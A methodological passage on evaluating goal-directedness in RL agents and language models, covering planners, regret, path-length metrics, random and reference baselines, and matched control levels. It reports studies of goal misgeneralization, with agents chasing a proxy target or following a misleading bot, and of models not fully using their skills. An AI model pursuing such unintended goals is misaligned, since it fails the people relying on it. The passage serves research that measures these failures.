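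Keys and Chests is harder because each chest needs a key and a detour for a spare key can increase the return. Suppose one plan opens the first chest on step 10 and the second on step 30, while another detours for a spare key and opens them on steps 14 and 18. With γ = 0.999, the first plan's return is 1.962 and the second plan's is 1.970.

The solver that Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote finds the best order by brute force. A level with 3 keys and 10 chests allows the mouse to open at most 3 chests. The solver counts the possible plans as follows:

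- The mouse can collect the 3 keys in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders.
- It can choose and order 3 of the 10 chests in 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways.
- It can interleave keys and chests in 5 ways without ever reaching a chest empty-handed. For example, it can collect all the keys first, or alternate between keys and chests.

Multiplying these gives 21,600 sequences. The total is the same for 10 keys and 3 chests, with the 6 and the 720 swapped.

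For each sequence, the solver looks up the distances between successive objects in the Floyd–Warshall table and adds them to find the step s on which the mouse opens each chest. It then sums γ^(s−1) over the chests. Any object the mouse can't reach within the 128-step limit counts as infinitely far away and contributes nothing. The highest total over all the sequences is the best return.

This calculation ignores any other keys and chests the mouse may walk over on the way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that walking over them can only raise the return, and that another sequence on the list already accounts for any gain, so the maximum is exact.

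Brute force works here because there are few keys and chests. With 10 of each, there would be about 2 × 10^17 sequences, and experimenters would need a more efficient search or an approximation. An approximate best return can make a competent agent look better or worse than it is, so experimenters should use the same approximation for edited levels and controls.

### Search effort as a measure of difficulty

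How much a planner has to search to solve a level can also indicate the level's difficulty. *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (Baghal, 2026) rates puzzles by the number of states a solver expands before it finds a solution. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a warehouse onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A solution with few pushes may still take a long search to find.

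Results from human players suggest that solution length alone is not enough to measure difficulty. Jarušek and Pelánek (2010), in *Difficulty Rating of Sokoban Puzzle*, put 35 puzzles online, all with four boxes and mazes of similar size. Nearly 300 people solved at least one, and median solving times ranged across puzzles from about a minute to almost an hour. Solving time correlated only weakly with the length of the shortest solution (r = 0.30) and not significantly with the number of possible states (r = −0.11).

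Two other measures did much better. One divided the boxes into two groups and counted how often a solver had to switch between them. Its rank correlation with solving time was 0.82, so puzzles that split into separate parts tended to be easier. The other was the average number of steps taken by a simulated player that mixed random moves with moves towards the solution. Its correlation was r = 0.76, though Jarušek and Pelánek fitted the simulation's one adjustable setting to these same 35 puzzles. In further work on more than 100 problems from three kinds of puzzle, they again found that static measures such as solution length did not capture large differences in difficulty.

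Solution length may measure difficulty better for machines than for people. *Procedural Generation of Initial States of Sokoban* (2019) notes that it correlates with the running time of search algorithms on puzzles such as the Rubik's Cube. The paper also proposes a measure called conflicts, which captures how much the parts of a puzzle interfere with each other. It compares two estimates of the solution length, one that considers k parts of the puzzle at a time and one that considers k − 1. In a small example, considering pairs gives an estimate of 7 and considering all three parts gives 9, so the three-way interaction adds 2 steps.

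A neural network may not find the same levels hard as a person or a search algorithm does. Search effort also depends on the planner. In an open grid, A* can head almost straight for the target while breadth-first search visits most of the squares before reaching it, so the same level can seem easy by one planner's count and hard by the other's. Experimenters can reduce this problem by choosing one planner in advance and matching edited and control levels on several measures, such as path length, wall density and states expanded. The choice of measure matters less if the levels match on all of them.

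### Levels with no solution

Planners also reveal unsolvable levels, which experimenters need to remove or allow for. Such levels are easy to create by accident. Baghal trained a neural network to generate Sokoban puzzles and checked 50,000 of them with a solver, which solved 77.4%. Removing a single wall made 94.5% of the rest solvable. Moving one wall to balance two levels can likewise make one of them unsolvable, so experimenters should run the planner again after every edit.

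The generators that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used put a wall on each free square with a probability of 25% and don't check that a path exists. Some levels therefore can't be solved, which limits the average return by an amount that depends on where the target is. In the corner maze, cheese in the corner has only two neighbouring squares, and both are walls in 1 level in 16. An interior square has four neighbours, which are all walls in only 1 level in 256, so moving the cheese out of the corner makes this simplest kind of enclosure rarer. Larger enclosures add to both figures.

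The maximum average proxy return is lower still, at about 0.7, because no agent can walk to the corner on about 30% of levels with randomly placed cheese. The corner square is a wall in 25% of these levels, and in roughly another 5% it is open but both its neighbours are walls. Treating 1 as the maximum would lead readers to underestimate how reliably the agents pursue the corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the unsolvable levels in their tests and used agents trained only on levels with randomly placed cheese as a guide to the highest return to expect. An unsolvable level can't count against an agent scored by regret, because the cheese is unreachable, so the best return is 0 and every policy has zero regret. But including such levels still lowers the average regret, which can hide failures on the solvable levels.

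Keeping only levels where the planner can reach both the intended target and the proxy target usually makes for a cleaner test. In the corner maze, the path to the corner must also avoid the cheese, because collecting the cheese ends the episode. This filter uses only the map, so it doesn't bias the results the way discarding runs after a death does. But it changes the mix of levels, since levels with fewer walls are more likely to pass. Experimenters should apply it to both edited and control levels and check that the two sets still match. Changing a generator's settings can also change the mix. When Baghal changed the generator's randomness setting from 1.0 to 0.6, the share of solvable puzzles rose by 3.8 percentage points, but the solver's median effort fell by 36%.

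Deciding whether a Sokoban puzzle has a solution can require an enormous search, because the shortest solution may be exponentially long. If a planner stops after a fixed number of states without finding a solution, the puzzle may be unsolvable or just hard. The planner's success rate within that limit is still a reasonable measure of difficulty for a set of levels.

### Success weighted by path length

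Robot navigation researchers often combine success and path length in a single score. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) Σ S_i · ℓ_i / max(p_i, ℓ_i).

Here N is the number of episodes, S_i is 1 if the agent succeeds in episode i and 0 otherwise, ℓ_i is the length of the shortest path, and p_i is the length of the path the agent took. SPL is still widely used. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) calls it a key metric, and *Mine Odyssey* uses it to score models in Minecraft.

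SPL measures how well an agent did, so only the shortest-path length ℓ_i in its formula reflects the level's difficulty. SPL is also hard to interpret in a test of goals. An agent that reaches the target in half of its episodes by the shortest path scores 0.5, and so does one that always reaches the target but takes twice as many steps as necessary. The first agent may be indifferent to the target and reach it only when it happens to be on the agent's usual route. Reporting success and path length separately distinguishes the two cases.

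Batra and colleagues list four faults of SPL:

- It treats all failures alike. A robot that travels 30 metres and stops just short of the target scores 0, as does one that never moves.
- It varies a lot between runs, because a tiny difference in where the robot stops can change its score from nearly 1 to 0.
- It ignores turning on the spot, so a robot can look all the way round before every move at no cost.
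- It can't compare sets of episodes whose optimal path lengths differ greatly, because the same detour costs more on a short path.

For edited levels, the most serious of these faults is that SPL penalizes the same number of wasted steps less on a longer path. An agent that wastes 2 steps scores 0.67 on a 4-step path and 0.86 on a 12-step path. Moving the target farther away would therefore raise the agent's SPL, even if its goal and skill stayed the same.

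*Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) adds that the shortest path isn't always the fastest. A robot that has to slow down for tight corners may arrive sooner by a longer, smoother route, but SPL would penalise it for the extra distance. The reference path may also be inexact. *Mine Odyssey* uses a simplified model of how players move and records the agent's position only about once a second, so it can miss some movement.

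Alongside SPL, Anderson and colleagues proposed that an agent must signal when it has finished, and that an episode counts as a success only if the agent is close to the target at that moment. This rule is useful for testing goals because it gives no credit for stumbling on the target, which is how many CoinRun agents collected moved coins. Researchers can also count how often an agent comes close to the target at any point. An agent that often passes the target but rarely stops there can evidently reach it, so its failures need another explanation, such as not recognising the target or not pursuing it. The usual version of CoinRun can't provide this evidence because touching the coin ends the game.

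### When the agent cannot see the whole map

A planner uses the full map, which many agents can't see, so its path length understates the difficulty for any agent that has to search. Suppose the cheese is 10 steps down either a left or a right corridor, and the mouse can't see it from the start. The planner reports d = 10 in both cases, but a mouse that guesses wrong walks 10 steps down one corridor, 10 back and 10 down the other, for a total of 30.

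Arghal and colleagues tried hiding each grid square until the agent came within 3 squares of it. GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly, walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also backtracked needlessly and headed for known dead ends, but it didn't walk into walls. These failures are hard to tell apart from a lack of goal-directedness, so Arghal and colleagues kept to fully visible grids. An A* path would also have been an unfair reference on the hidden grids, where even an ideal agent sometimes has to turn back.

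*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* offers a fairer comparison called restricted regret, written G_Φ. It compares the agent with the best policy in Φ instead of the best policy of all, where Φ is the set of policies that choose actions using only what the agent can observe. For an agent without memory, such as the CoinRun agents that Langosco and colleagues trained, Φ contains only policies that respond to the current image.

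Restricting the policies isn't enough if experimenters look at one level at a time. "Always go left" is an available policy, and it is perfect on levels with the cheese on the left. "Always go right" is perfect on the others. The best available return on each level is therefore the same as the planner's. The restriction matters only over a mix of levels Λ, where a single policy has to cope with both:

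G_Φ(π; Λ) = [max V(π′; Λ) − V(π; Λ)] + min G_Φ(π′; Λ),

with the maximum and minimum taken over the policies π′ in Φ. The part in brackets is the agent's own shortfall from the best available policy. The last term is the irreducible regret, which no available policy can avoid.

Suppose each corridor is equally likely to hold the cheese, the episode ends after 20 steps, and success counts as 1 without discounting. The mouse has time to try only one corridor, so no policy available to it succeeds more than 50% of the time. If it succeeds 40% of the time, its average regret against the planner is 0.6, but 0.5 of that is unavoidable and only 0.1 is its own shortfall. Compared with the planner, the mouse looks as if it has little interest in cheese, even though it does almost as well as possible given what it could have seen.

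Finding the best policy in Φ is usually much harder than finding a shortest path, because the search has to cover what the agent might have observed as well as where it is. For levels larger than a small maze, experimenters will often have to estimate the best policy by training other agents with the same view of the level.

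## What do baseline agents show that a planner cannot?

A planner computes the best score that a level allows. It can't show how often an agent would reach an object by accident, or how much of the best score a trained network with imperfect skill would achieve. To find this out, experimenters run other agents on the same levels and test parts of the tested agent's skill separately. They have four yardsticks:

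- A random policy picks its actions by chance. Its score shows how much an agent can earn on a level with no skill and no goal.
- A goal-agnostic baseline agent may move skilfully, but it has no information about the objects under test or no preference for any of them. Its score shows how often an agent reaches an object only because the object lies on its way.
- A capable reference agent has trained for the intended goal on levels like the edited ones. Its score shows what an agent of that design can achieve there.
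- The tested agent's own skill on subtasks, such as making one particular jump, shows how well it could do if it applied all of its skill to the whole task.

Random policies and goal-agnostic agents set a floor for the tested agent's score, while reference agents and subtask scores set a ceiling. A score is hard to interpret without both. Without a floor, for example, the coins that Armstrong and colleagues' CoinRun agent collected by chance would have looked like evidence that it was pursuing coins.

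### Random policies

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, used a random policy to check whether their agents were still competent in the test. They followed up a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. To make the test cleaner, they shrank the mazes to 5 by 5 squares, removed dead ends and let either object end the episode. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000. In most experiments they trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels, and tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels.

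Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured skill by the average number of steps an agent took to reach either object. Trained agents took about 4 steps and a random agent took 96. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps, so even the random agent usually reached an object. If they had counted only successes, the random agent would have looked nearly as good as the trained ones.

An average can still hide two very different kinds of behaviour. An agent that finishes 60% of levels in 4 steps and gets stuck on the rest for all 500 would average 202 steps, which is worse than random, even though its median is 4. Ramanauskas and Şimşek rarely saw this, but it is easy to report the median as well.

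An agent can score below a random policy either because it is incompetent or because it competently pursues the wrong goal. Of the 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, one did worse than random when each of the two lines on offer appeared in only one colour channel, because its skill had broken down. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, the agent that followed a misleading bot around the coloured spheres also scored far below random. Random movement there usually earned 0 or 1, but the agent followed the bot well enough to collect one penalty after another. Experimenters have to look at what an agent did to tell which explanation applies.

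### Reaching an object by accident

Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured preference by counting how often an agent reached one object before the other. Even an agent that pursues only the gem can reach the line first, because the line sometimes lies on the way to the gem, and stepping on the line ends the episode.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured how often an agent accidentally steps on an object by testing one on mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line. It couldn't detect the object, so these were accidents. They therefore treated a share of 80% as full preference for an object.

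The same figure can be used to correct intermediate results. Suppose an agent heads for the gem in a fraction q of runs and for the line in the rest, and steps on the wrong object first in 20% of runs either way. The share of runs in which it reaches the gem first is then

s = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), so q = (s − 0.2) / 0.6.

An agent that reaches the gem first in 65% of runs was heading for it in 75%. Without this correction, an experimenter would underestimate every strong preference and conclude that an agent with no interest in lines wanted them in one run out of five.

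Shares above 80% can also indicate that an agent avoids the other object. Some agents trained to reach a red line reached it before a blue or green line in more than 80% of runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents may have perceived the blue and green lines as walls. An agent that walks around an object will step on it less often than one that can't see it, so a baseline agent that can't see the object helps distinguish avoidance from indifference. A planner can't do this, because its routes don't show which objects a trained agent steers around.

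The 20% figure applies only to those mazes and came from a single agent. In a corridor, an agent can't reach the far object without stepping on the near one, but in a large open room it would seldom step on the wrong one by accident. So experimenters need to measure the rate again on their own levels, with the invisible object in the same places as the real one. *Goal Misgeneralization* used an invisible coin in the same way.

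Without a baseline, it can be hard to tell whether an agent that reaches an object was pursuing it. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B grids that contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs. They also found that 75% of the model's non-optimal moves went towards the key. This seems like better evidence that the key attracted the model, but the layout could also explain it. Non-optimal moves tend to lead away from the goal square, so if the key lay behind the model, most of its mistakes would have gone towards the key even if the key had no effect on it. Running the model on the same grids without the key, and counting non-optimal moves towards the square where the key had been, would show how much of the 75% to expect without the key.

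### Agents trained for the intended goal

A floor is the score an indifferent agent would get, but an agent can also score near the floor because the task is too hard for it. Experimenters can test whether difficulty is the reason by training another agent to do the task.

In the apples-and-shields experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues compared the agent trained on 25-step episodes with agents trained on 100-step and 200-step episodes and with a random agent. The agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields it no longer needed. For each training episode length, they trained ten agents, dropped the best and the worst, and ran each of the others for 100 episodes of 200 steps.

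The agents trained on 100 and 200 steps behaved almost identically. Once the monsters were gone, they collected shields at roughly the same rate as the random agent, which shows roughly how many shields an agent picks up just by wandering. The 200-step agents therefore show that a network of this design can learn to switch to apples, and that the later part of an episode doesn't force a competent agent to collect shields.

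The 200-step agents had the advantage of having practised in a world without monsters, which the 25-step agent had hardly ever seen. This is unlikely to matter much here, because walking to an apple takes the same skill as walking to a shield, and the 25-step agent could clearly walk to shields. It would matter more for a coin on a high ledge, because a reference agent would have practised a jump that the tested agent never needed.

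The random agent isn't an ideal floor either. It often doubles back, whereas an agent going from apple to apple covers more ground and would step on more shields by accident, so an agent that collects shields only as often as the random one might be avoiding them slightly. A better floor would be an apple-collecting agent that can't see shields.

Another experiment by Shah and colleagues combined a floor and a ceiling in one score. An agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left, so the best long-run policy was to spare trees when they were scarce. To see how eager the agent was to chop when n trees remained, they calculated its affinity for trees:

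affinity = (return of the agent − return of a random policy) / (return of a greedy policy − return of a random policy).

All three returns came from separate 200-step episodes in which every felled tree reappeared at once, keeping the number of trees at n. An affinity of 0 means the agent chops no more than a random policy, and 1 means it chops as much as a policy that always goes for trees. Early in training, the agent had a clear affinity for trees even with only one to three of them, and it wiped out the trees in most copies of the environment. By the end of training, its affinity was near zero with up to six trees and rose sharply from seven.

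The ceiling here is the score of an agent that pursues the unintended goal of chopping as fast as possible, so a high score is a bad sign when trees are scarce. Shah and colleagues also mention that the test episodes differed in difficulty from normal running. In normal running, the agent chops the nearest trees first, so the remaining ones tend to be far away, but in the test episodes the trees were placed at random.

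*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* includes baseline agents trained only on distinguishing levels. Their scores show how much of the achievable return the network can learn to collect, which a planner can't show. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave them the same network and amount of training as the agents under test, which makes the comparison fair in that respect. The baseline also took little compute, since training one agent in the simpler mazes by the standard method took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor.

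An average ceiling may be wrong for particular levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested individual agents on 122 levels with the same walls and starting position but different cheese positions. Some training methods left blind spots, places where the agent failed to get the cheese although it succeeded elsewhere. If a reference agent has a blind spot where the experimenters put the coin, the level will look harder than it is. The experimenters may then blame difficulty when a tested agent misses the coin, even if the agent wasn't pursuing it.

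One remedy is to train several reference agents with different seeds and compare them on each level, since a single agent could easily be unusual. The seed can matter a great deal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents by the same procedure to reach a yellow line, then offered them a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many preferred the line, and others preferred the gem.

Experimenters also need a new reference agent for each kind of edit. In Keys and Chests, the agents trained only on distinguishing levels provided a reasonable performance ceiling for those levels, but a poor one for levels where keys were scarce.

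Retraining also makes the comparison less equal, because it gives the reference agent practice that the tested agent lacked. The definition of capability in *Goal Misgeneralization* suggests a fairer test, in which experimenters copy the tested agent, train the copy for the intended goal on edited levels, and measure how much training it needs to match the reference agent. If the copy needs 2% of the training that a new agent needs, the tested agent probably had most of the skill already, but if it needs 80%, the tested agent may have failed for lack of skill.

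### The agent's own skill on subtasks

Instead of training a second agent, experimenters can measure the tested agent's skill at each part of a task and calculate how well it should do at the whole. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did this with language models. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as

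GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_0]) / (E[R_c] − E[R_0]).

Here E[R_π] is the average return the model achieved, E[R_0] is the average return of random choices, and E[R_c] is the average return the model would achieve if it fully used its capabilities, c. A score of 1 means the model used all its skill, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse than chance. A score above 1 means the experimenters underestimated the model's skill.

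The hard part is estimating E[R_c]. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Everitt and colleagues first gave the model a separate task in which it only had to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times, as follows:

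1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's actual runs.
2. For each block, draw one of the recorded errors at random and add it to the true height.
3. Choose the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.
4. Record the true height of the tower they make.

The average over all simulations is E[R_c]. For E[R_0], the simulation picks two blocks at random.

A small invented example shows how this works. Three blocks are 10, 8 and 6 cm tall, so the possible towers are 18, 16 and 14 cm tall and a random choice averages 16 cm. In the separate task, the model's estimates were always 1.2 cm too high or 1.2 cm too low, equally often. With errors of that size, it chooses wrongly only when it underestimates the 8 cm block and overestimates the 6 cm one, which happens a quarter of the time. It then builds a 16 cm tower instead of an 18 cm one, so E[R_c] is 0.75 × 18 + 0.25 × 16 = 17.5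 cm. If the towers the model actually builds average 17 cm, its goal-directedness is

(17 − 16) / (17.5 − 16) = 0.67.

A planner that knows the true heights would always build the 18 cm tower, and the model falls 1 cm short of that. Based on the subtask scores, 0.5 cm of this shortfall comes from the model's limited skill at measuring and 0.5 cm from not using the skill it has.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, on four tasks with three to five blocks. One task was only to measure the blocks' heights. Another was to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible. A third was to divide the blocks and also build the towers while random events disturbed the work. The last was to do all of this without being given the heights. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they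 had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

Performance was often a poor guide to goal-directedness. When building the towers was part of the task, no model performed perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as their subtask scores predicted, so their goal-directedness was very high. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built towers nearly perfectly when asked to, yet did no better than the others on the whole task, so their goal-directedness was lower. Compared with a planner, all of these models would have shown a similar shortfall. These models are far behind current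 ones, so the results are more useful for demonstrating the method than for judging what models do now.

Performance could also have dropped because the larger tasks involve longer conversations, which can make language models less accurate. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when given the whole task at once, though Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some settings. Conversation length therefore explains at most part of the drop.

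The method assumes that the model understands how the subtasks fit together. If it doesn't, a lack of planning skill will look like a lack of effort. Judging by the logs, the models nearly always did understand, though on three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. The method also assumes that the model tries harder on the subtasks than on the whole task. If it is careless in both, the experimenters will underestimate its skill and overestimate its goal-directedness. The formula also becomes unstable when the ceiling is close to the floor. If E[R_c] in the example were 16.2 cm, an average tower of 16.1 cm would score 0.5 and one of 16.3 cm would score 1.5.

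A low score also doesn't show what else the model is pursuing. Everitt and colleagues suggest that training to keep answers short or finish quickly could conflict with careful measurement. In that case the model has a competing goal, and the formula measures only how much that goal reduces performance on the stated one.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more fundamental objection, that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. The scores do depend on the experimenters' choices, including how to split up the task and what to count as random. But the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on two other measures, including whether they rebuilt a tower after it fell. Such agreement would be unlikely if the choices were purely arbitrary. The scores are safer for comparing models under fixed choices than for saying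 how goal-directed any one model is.

Subtask scores can also help explain an agent's behavior when the coin has been moved. Suppose the coin lies on a ledge beyond a monster. Experimenters can measure how often the agent gets past such a monster and how often it makes such a jump. They should test the jump on levels where the ledge is part of the only route to the end. If they tested it by putting a coin on the ledge, an agent with no interest in coins wouldn't jump, and they would wrongly conclude that it lacked the skill. If the agent passes the monster 95% of the time and makes the jump 80% of the time, and the two are independent, it should be able to collect the coin in 76% of runs. A collection rate of 70% is close to what a coin-seeking agent with those skills would achieve, but if the rate is 20%, limits in those two skills don't explain the low rate.

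Arghal and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity to study the limits of its skill as an agent. They trained small classifiers to reconstruct the grid from that activity, then checked whether moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. On average, 57.9% were. They conclude that many of the model's errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This may be right, but the figure should be compared with the share of random moves that would be right on the reconstructed grids. The reconstructions reproduced walls poorly, and on a grid with few walls about half of all random moves are optimal.

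### Comparing two agents before and after an edit

Experimenters often run both the tested agent and a reference agent on the original and edited levels. If the edit makes the coin harder to reach, the reference agent's success rate should fall too, and the tested agent's result needs another explanation only if its rate falls more. But which agent's rate fell more can depend on how the experimenters measure the fall.

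In an invented example, an edit lowers the tested agent's success rate from 90% to 60% and the reference agent's from 98% to 70%. One can compare these drops in percentage points, by the share of successes each agent keeps, or by the odds (successes divided by failures). The last column of the table shows what the tested agent's success rate would have been after the edit if its drop, on each measure, had equaled the reference agent's.

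| Measure | Tested agent | Reference agent | Predicted rate for the tested agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | Loses 30 | Loses 28 | 62% |
| Share of successes kept | 66.7% | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| Odds | From 9 to 1.5, a 6-fold fall | From 49 to 2.33, a 21-fold fall | 30% |

On the first two measures, the tested agent does slightly worse than predicted, and on the third it does far better. Statisticians usually use the logarithm of the odds, which falls by 1.79 for the tested agent and 3.04 for the reference agent. An experimenter who picks the measure after seeing the results could report that the tested agent lost either more or much less than the reference agent.

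The right measure depends on how the edit makes the level harder. If the edit adds one hurdle and leaves the rest of the level alone, it multiplies each agent's success rate by that agent's chance of clearing the hurdle, so the share of successes kept is the natural measure. Log-odds suit a model in which success depends on the difference between an agent's skill and a level's difficulty, as chess ratings predict a result from the difference between two players' ratings. Experimenters should decide which measure fits the edit before running the test.

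Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, modelled agents' choices between two objects in a maze. They gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the log-odds of choosing one object over the other equal the difference between their scores. After fitting the scores to three quarters of the pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. This is good evidence that the log-odds scale suits preferences between objects, but it doesn't show that the scale suits changes in difficulty.

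Log-odds are also very sensitive to small changes in rates near 0% and 100%. If the reference agent in the example had started at 96% instead of 98%, the predicted rate for the tested agent would rise from 30% to 47%. With 100 runs per rate, chance could easily produce that two-point difference. It could also easily produce the difference between losing 30 points and losing 28, which has a standard error of about 7.5 points.

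If both agents start with the same success rate, all three measures agree on which one lost more. Experimenters can sometimes arrange this by saving copies of the reference agent during training and using one whose success rate on the original levels matches the tested agent's. But a less trained copy may have different weaknesses, so they should check that it fails on similar levels.

How an agent fails can be more informative than how much its success rate drops. Brown and Young recorded separately how often an agent reached the first object, the second object or neither within 200 steps, so an agent that got lost didn't count as having made a choice. Suppose the reference agent fails on the edited levels only by dying on the way to the coin, while the tested agent usually runs past the coin to the wall. Their success rates may be similar, but only the tested agent's failures suggest that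 it has a goal other than reaching the coin.

A reference agent also can't replace a floor. Suppose an agent that only runs right would hit the moved coin by accident in 55% of runs. The tested agent's 60% would then be only a third of the way from this floor to the reference agent's 70%. The tested agent's success rate fell by about as much as the reference agent's, but this doesn't show that it was seeking the coin and found the edited levels harder. An agent that never sought the coin would also have done well on the original levels, where the coin was at the end, and nearly as well on the edited ones.

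### Baseline agents have habits too

Each of these comparisons uses another agent's behavior as a measurement, and that agent's own tendencies can distort the result. Even a random policy has this problem, because someone has to decide which options it chooses between.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that when both objects were invisible, some of their agents took only 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for the random agent. They wondered what algorithm these agents were using. They had suggested that agents in the original mazes, where the line was often too small to appear in the agent's input, might learn a search rule such as following the left wall. Such a rule could also help when the objects are invisible.

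A simpler explanation may also be that the random agent wasted most of its steps. The game accepts 15 actions, but only four do anything in these mazes, and trained agents quickly learn to use only those four. If the random agent chose among all 15, only about 26 of its 96 steps were attempts to move. A random agent restricted to the four working actions would then need about 26 steps, so 38 would not indicate a clever search. Testing such an agent would settle this.

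The random baseline of Everitt and colleagues also includes some skill. Their definition uses a policy that chooses actions at random, but their simulation picks two random blocks and assumes the tower gets built. Truly random actions would often build nothing. In the invented example with three blocks, lowering the baseline from 16 cm to 0 would raise the model's goal-directedness from 0.67 to 0.97. Picking random blocks is probably the more useful baseline because it isolates the choice of blocks, which the task is meant to test, but readers need to know which baseline the experimenters used.

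Hiding the object from the tested agent avoids some of these problems, since the agent keeps its own routes and jumping skills, but it can introduce others. An agent that has always had a target in view may behave strangely without one, for example by standing still. It would then hit the hidden object less often than an indifferent agent that kept moving, and the floor would be too low. Leaving one visible target in the level, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did when they measured the 20% rate, gives the agent a reason to keep moving.

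A reference agent's habits can affect the ceiling in the same way. If it learned to approach coins from the left, it may do badly when an edit makes the coin easiest to reach from the right, and the edit will seem to add more difficulty than it does. Experimenters can check for this by comparing the reference agent with a planner. If the planner finds a short, safe route on a level where the reference agent usually fails, the agent is a poor measure of that level's difficulty.

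It also helps to use baselines with different habits, such as a random policy, a simple scripted policy and the tested agent with the object hidden. If they reach the moved coin in 52%, 55% and 57% of runs, a tested agent that reaches it in 85% clearly does so more often than an indifferent agent would, whichever baseline best represents indifference. If they reach it in 20%, 55% and 80%, the experimenters don't yet know how often an indifferent agent would reach the coin on those levels.

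## How are matched control levels built?

Experimenters can estimate how much harder an edit made a level by running other agents on it. They can also build a matched control level, which has the same difficulty, visibility and layout as the edited level but lacks the goal-relevant change. If the agent behaves differently on the two levels, that change is the likely cause, although in practice every way of building a control leaves some other difference between them.

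### Moving only the target

The simplest approach is to move only the target and keep the walls and the start the same. Langosco and colleagues compared this with moving only the start in a small gridworld. When the target moved, one policy still walked to the target's training position. When the start moved, another policy got stuck. The researchers then checked whether each path looked more like that of an agent heading for some accessible square or a device with fixed responses. The first policy counted as an agent and the second did not, so the method distinguished goal misgeneralization from capability failure.

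*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* applies the first of these edits to a whole maze, using the 122 levels mentioned earlier, which differ only in where the cheese is. The maze has 169 squares, so 122 cheese positions and one start leave only 46 squares for walls. For each training setup in the corner maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran one trained agent for 512 steps on each level. They then coloured each square on a map of the maze by the agent's average return when the cheese was there.

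The maps show that agents generally got the cheese from more squares if their training included more levels with randomly placed cheese, or if it used a more advanced method of selecting practice levels. A test with a single new cheese position could easily have missed the blind spots that appear on some of these maps.

A low return on these maps means that the agent often failed to get the cheese, because taking longer reduces the return only slightly. With a discount factor of 0.999, even cheese collected on the last permitted step, the 128th, yields a return of 0.88. But the 122 levels vary in difficulty, because the cheese can be anywhere from one step away to the far side of the maze, and the turns and dead ends on the way also differ.

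Two agents with different goals could both fail to collect cheese on many squares. An agent that only seeks the top-left corner would collect cheese there and on its route, and miss it almost everywhere else. An agent that seeks cheese but has a 3% chance of a fatal mistake at each step would succeed 74% of the time at 10 steps and 54% at 20, whatever the direction. To tell them apart, experimenters can compare success rates on squares at the same path length from the start, some on the way to the corner and some in the opposite direction. If the rates differ by direction, distance can't be the reason, though the agent's greater practice at going up and left still could be.

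Small blind spots also need caution because they can arise by chance. An agent that never finds the cheese uses all 128 steps of every episode, so 512 steps cover only four episodes. An agent that succeeds half the time would start with four failures on about 1 level in 16, producing seven or eight false blind spots on a map of 122 squares. Each map also shows only the first of eight agents trained in the same way, and the others may have failed elsewhere.

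### Placing targets at equal distances

Experimenters can remove differences in distance by using a planner to find two squares equally far from the start. For example, to test whether an agent seeks a gem or the end of a corridor, they can put both 12 steps away so that neither choice saves steps.

*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes a scene of this kind from AGENT, a benchmark that tests whether machines can infer what an animated character wants. The benchmark first shows the machine which obstacles the character will cross to reach each target. The test scene has no obstacles and both targets are equally far away, so effort gives the character no reason to choose one over the other.

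Sometimes matching time matters more than matching distance. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) tests whether AI systems expect the same things of an agent as infants do, such as that it will take an efficient path. A system might seem to expect efficiency when it only expects short animations. One of the tests therefore starts the target closer to the agent when the path is inefficient, so that this path takes exactly as long as the efficient one.

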